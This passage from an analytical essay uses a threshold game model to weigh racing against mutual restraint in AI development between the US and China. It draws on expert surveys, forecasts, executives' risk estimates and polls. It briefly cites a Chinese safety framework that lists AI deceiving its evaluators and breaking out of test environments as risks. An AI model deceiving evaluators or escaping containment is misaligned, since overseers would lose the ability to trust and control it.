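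Other changes to how the question is asked have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X." Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. If the researchers' 5 percent estimate were reduced as much, disaster would have to be about 20 million times as bad as victory is good for restraint to be self-interested. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace replies that someone who meant a millionth would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result.

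Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them assumed the existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result cannot be explained by worried people being more likely to respond. That addresses the concern about a biased sample better than the concern about leading questions, since people who have hardly thought about a subject are the most easily influenced by how a question is worded.

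In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, without suggesting an answer (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use. The survey had more respondents than Grace's but a lower response rate. The published rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses analyzed come to about 4 percent of the invitations.

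Both surveys can be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud. At that probability, restraint is the best response to restraint if disaster is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Answers to an open-ended question about worries cannot show whether researchers think disaster is that bad relative to victory.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent a faster one. The question is close to claim (a), that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing, though it concerns humanity and not the racers. Since 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, many researchers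 evidently saw a serious risk and still did not choose a slower speed for everyone.

Survey respondents may have changed their minds since 2023, when they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. By October 2026, OpenAI had published a collection of AI-written mathematics, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman was wondering whether AI would make his profession obsolete.

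### Forecasts of slow and fast progress

The most useful recent survey for a race model is the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers how the danger depends on speed. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

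| Progress in AI until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose mutual restraint leads to the slow scenario and racing to the rapid one, and mutual restraint gives each side half the value of a victory. If we count the danger up to 2100, restraint is the best response to restraint when disaster is more than about 5 times as bad as victory is good. A president who looked no further than 2030, but expected the whole prize by then, would race unless disaster was more than 53 times as bad as victory is good. But the experts may have considered more than speed. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, which could happen because the technology stalled, without anyone choosing restraint.

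The definition of a disaster changes survey estimates as much as the wording of the question does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. A loss of that size is only slightly more than Anthropic raised in its share sale, and it would hardly deter a government that expected AI to make it dominant.

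Survey answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard talk about the danger answered nearly the same extinction question as Grace's researchers, and their median was around 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. They had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so expertise in AI does not guarantee an informed answer.

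### What the people building AI say

Amodei has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes this estimate, along with AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent. Altman has said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Hassabis has said the risk is probably non-negligible, but both dislike putting a number on it.

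Some of their present and former staff give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The threshold depends on the danger if the race continues, so Williams's conditional estimate is closer to what it requires. Someone who expects governments to step in could think that racing is very dangerous and still give a low overall estimate.

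Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. David Sacks told developers to "stop pretending" that they needed permission to slow down or that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). Liability does give them a selfish reason to be careful. But in a stag hunt, a developer that sincerely fears disaster will still race if its rivals do, so its failure to stop unilaterally does not prove that its fear is insincere. Conduct that requires a sacrifice, such as Anthropic's delay, is better evidence of belief than an estimate in an interview.

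### What the players think they can win

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to Aditya Sinha's column in The New Indian Express. Sinha interprets such remarks as assuming the maximum winner's advantage in the KU Leuven model, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

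In the simple threshold model, Trump's remark about winning raises W, and with it the danger he should be willing to accept. Bessent's remark is about losing, which does not change the threshold but makes a government require more confidence that its rival will pause. Inspections can provide some of that confidence, but they cannot change a government's desire to win for its own sake.

Chinese officials have been more specific about the danger than about the prize. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a new official safety framework lists risks such as AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of test environments. The framework is guidance, not law. When Reuters asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, the Foreign Ministry answered that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt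 global governance. That answer does not show how much Beijing would sacrifice to come first. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to build superintelligence, but a company's ambitions are poor evidence of what its government wants.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the prize is as large as advocates of racing suppose. They question whether the first country to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Progress may be continuous, so that a country would need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them, whereas advocates seem to imagine a level of capability at which a slight lead would be enough.

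A lead that large would be hard to get and keep. Followers can copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and stopping a determined major state takes level 5. A state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also sabotage the leader. Even a country with much better AI would have to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers.

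They acknowledge an important exception for AI that can improve its own training methods, because it could open up a lead quickly. Researchers have not ruled this out. The median respondent in Grace's survey gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would accelerate explosively within two years of AI outdoing people at every task.

This disagreement can change whether a player should race. Suppose a decisive victory is worth 10, an ordinary lead 1, and a disaster −90. A player that is sure coming first is decisive should race against a restrained rival if the danger is below 10 percent. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that coming first is decisive, the expected prize W falls to 2.8 and the threshold to 3 percent. A player that accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent would race in the first case and hold back in the second.

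Their other main argument, that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit, changes the game less by itself. In their payoff table, each side gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone and 0 from restraining alone. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt only when racing alone is worth less than 3, and doubts about the prize help lower that value.

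### What the public wants

In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

Elected governments care about such figures because they weigh the risk of losing office. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, so that racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if the danger is below 10 percent. A government that puts the danger at 9 percent expects to gain only a tenth of the value of victory by racing, so the prospect of angry voters could easily change its choice. A government that puts it at 5 percent expects to gain half that value, so voters would have to threaten it with a much larger loss. Public opinion therefore matters most to governments that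 are already close to the threshold.

Voters may also punish a government that lets China win the AI race, and many dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes data centers that have angered communities over farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump still supports the data centers even as politicians in both parties back away.

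American polls also cover the public of only one of the two main rivals. In Grace's survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment than the rest. This is weak evidence about Chinese public opinion, since the group was drawn from Asia as a whole and included only researchers. Whatever the Chinese public believes, it also cannot vote its government out.

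### Three players at the threshold

The next table applies the threshold to three players who face a restrained rival. The president's figure is an assumption about what someone might mean by calling the warnings exaggerated.

| Player | Chance of disaster | How many times as bad as victory is good disaster must be for restraint to pay | Choice if it is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head with Amodei's estimate | 10% to 25% | 9 to 3 | Restrain (indifferent at 10%) |
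| Government that accepts the median researcher's estimate | 5% | 19 | Race |
| President who thinks the warnings are exaggerated | 0.1% | 999 | Race |

The company head and the government may disagree about very little. The government would also hold back if it thought disaster was 20 times as bad as victory is good, which is easy to believe if the disaster is extinction. Arguments about how terrible extinction would be are unlikely to move the president, who would first need evidence that it could happen.

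### When one player denies the danger

Different beliefs can ruin an agreement even if most of the players want it. Suppose there are two players, one of whom is worried about disaster. The worried player puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and thinks it would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. It also thinks losing would be as bad as winning would be good. The other player agrees about winning and losing but thinks there is no danger. The numbers below show the payoff each player expects given its own beliefs, with the worried player's first.

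| | Denier restrains | Denier races |
|---|---|---|
| Worried player restrains | 0, 0 | −2.6, +1 |
| Worried player races | −1, −1 | −1.8, 0 |

The player who denies the danger does better by racing, whatever the other does. The worried player would restrain itself if the denier did, but since the denier won't, the worried player races too. Both end up in a race that the worried player expects to be a calamity. It can't prevent this by promising restraint, because the denier would race anyway.

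A penalty greater than 1 would still make the denier restrain when its rival does, because a penalty can deter it even if it doesn't believe in the danger. Evidence could also persuade it, but only if it came to believe that the danger was above 10 percent.

Two players who both worry about the danger can fall into the same trap if each thinks the other denies it. Trump said that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen, but when reporters asked later that day whether he was minimizing the risks, he replied, "I'm not downplaying." A government may want to seem unworried, because a party that looks content to race can hold out for better terms. But seeming unworried can also convince a cautious rival that restraint is hopeless.

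With three or more players, one that denies the danger does the most harm if it has the talent and chips to reach the frontier. If it can't reach the frontier, the others can ignore it.

### Whether fear is rising fast enough

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer to their self-interest than people assume. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, includes the pause letter, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the international summits that followed, and the founding of government AI safety institutes.

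That shows attention to the danger, but a single poll cannot show a trend. Grace's surveys, the best series that asks the same questions over time, show no increase in concern between 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' forecast for AI that outdoes people at every task moved 13 years closer. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change.

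American policy also changed direction. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July had "Winning the Race" in its title. The events of 2026 support the claim better. Leaders of the main American companies called for a slower pace, and Chinese regulators named the dangers of AI escaping control. The Indian Express reported that the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI.

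Even so, the KU Leuven model also depends on the ratio of the harm from a disaster to the value of winning, which polls do not measure. The model's 15 percent chance of disaster is three times the median answer to most of Grace's questions but close to the mean. Equal rivals must put the ratio above 1.6 for a mutual pause to last, and above 8.9 to pause without trust. Nobody has asked the leaders of the United States or China for their ratio, and it need not rise with their fear of AI, because the advances that make AI more frightening also make winning look more valuable.

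A mutual pause also depends on the less worried state, so a higher average estimate is not enough. If one of two equal rivals puts the ratio at 5 and the other at 1, both race. If the first raises its estimate to 10, it pauses alone, and the chance of disaster falls only from 15 to about 12 percent.

Sinha concludes from the model that a lagging state stops racing when it fears disaster more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this, since doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the ratio at which the laggard will pause alongside it from about 3.6 to 4.1. A laggard with almost no chance of winning safely has less to lose by gambling. On this view, evidence about the July attack might do more to slow China than another export control, provided Beijing believed it.

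Governments may act on the danger before they fear it enough to adopt a moratorium. The experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government can restrict a release and still let the company keep developing the system.
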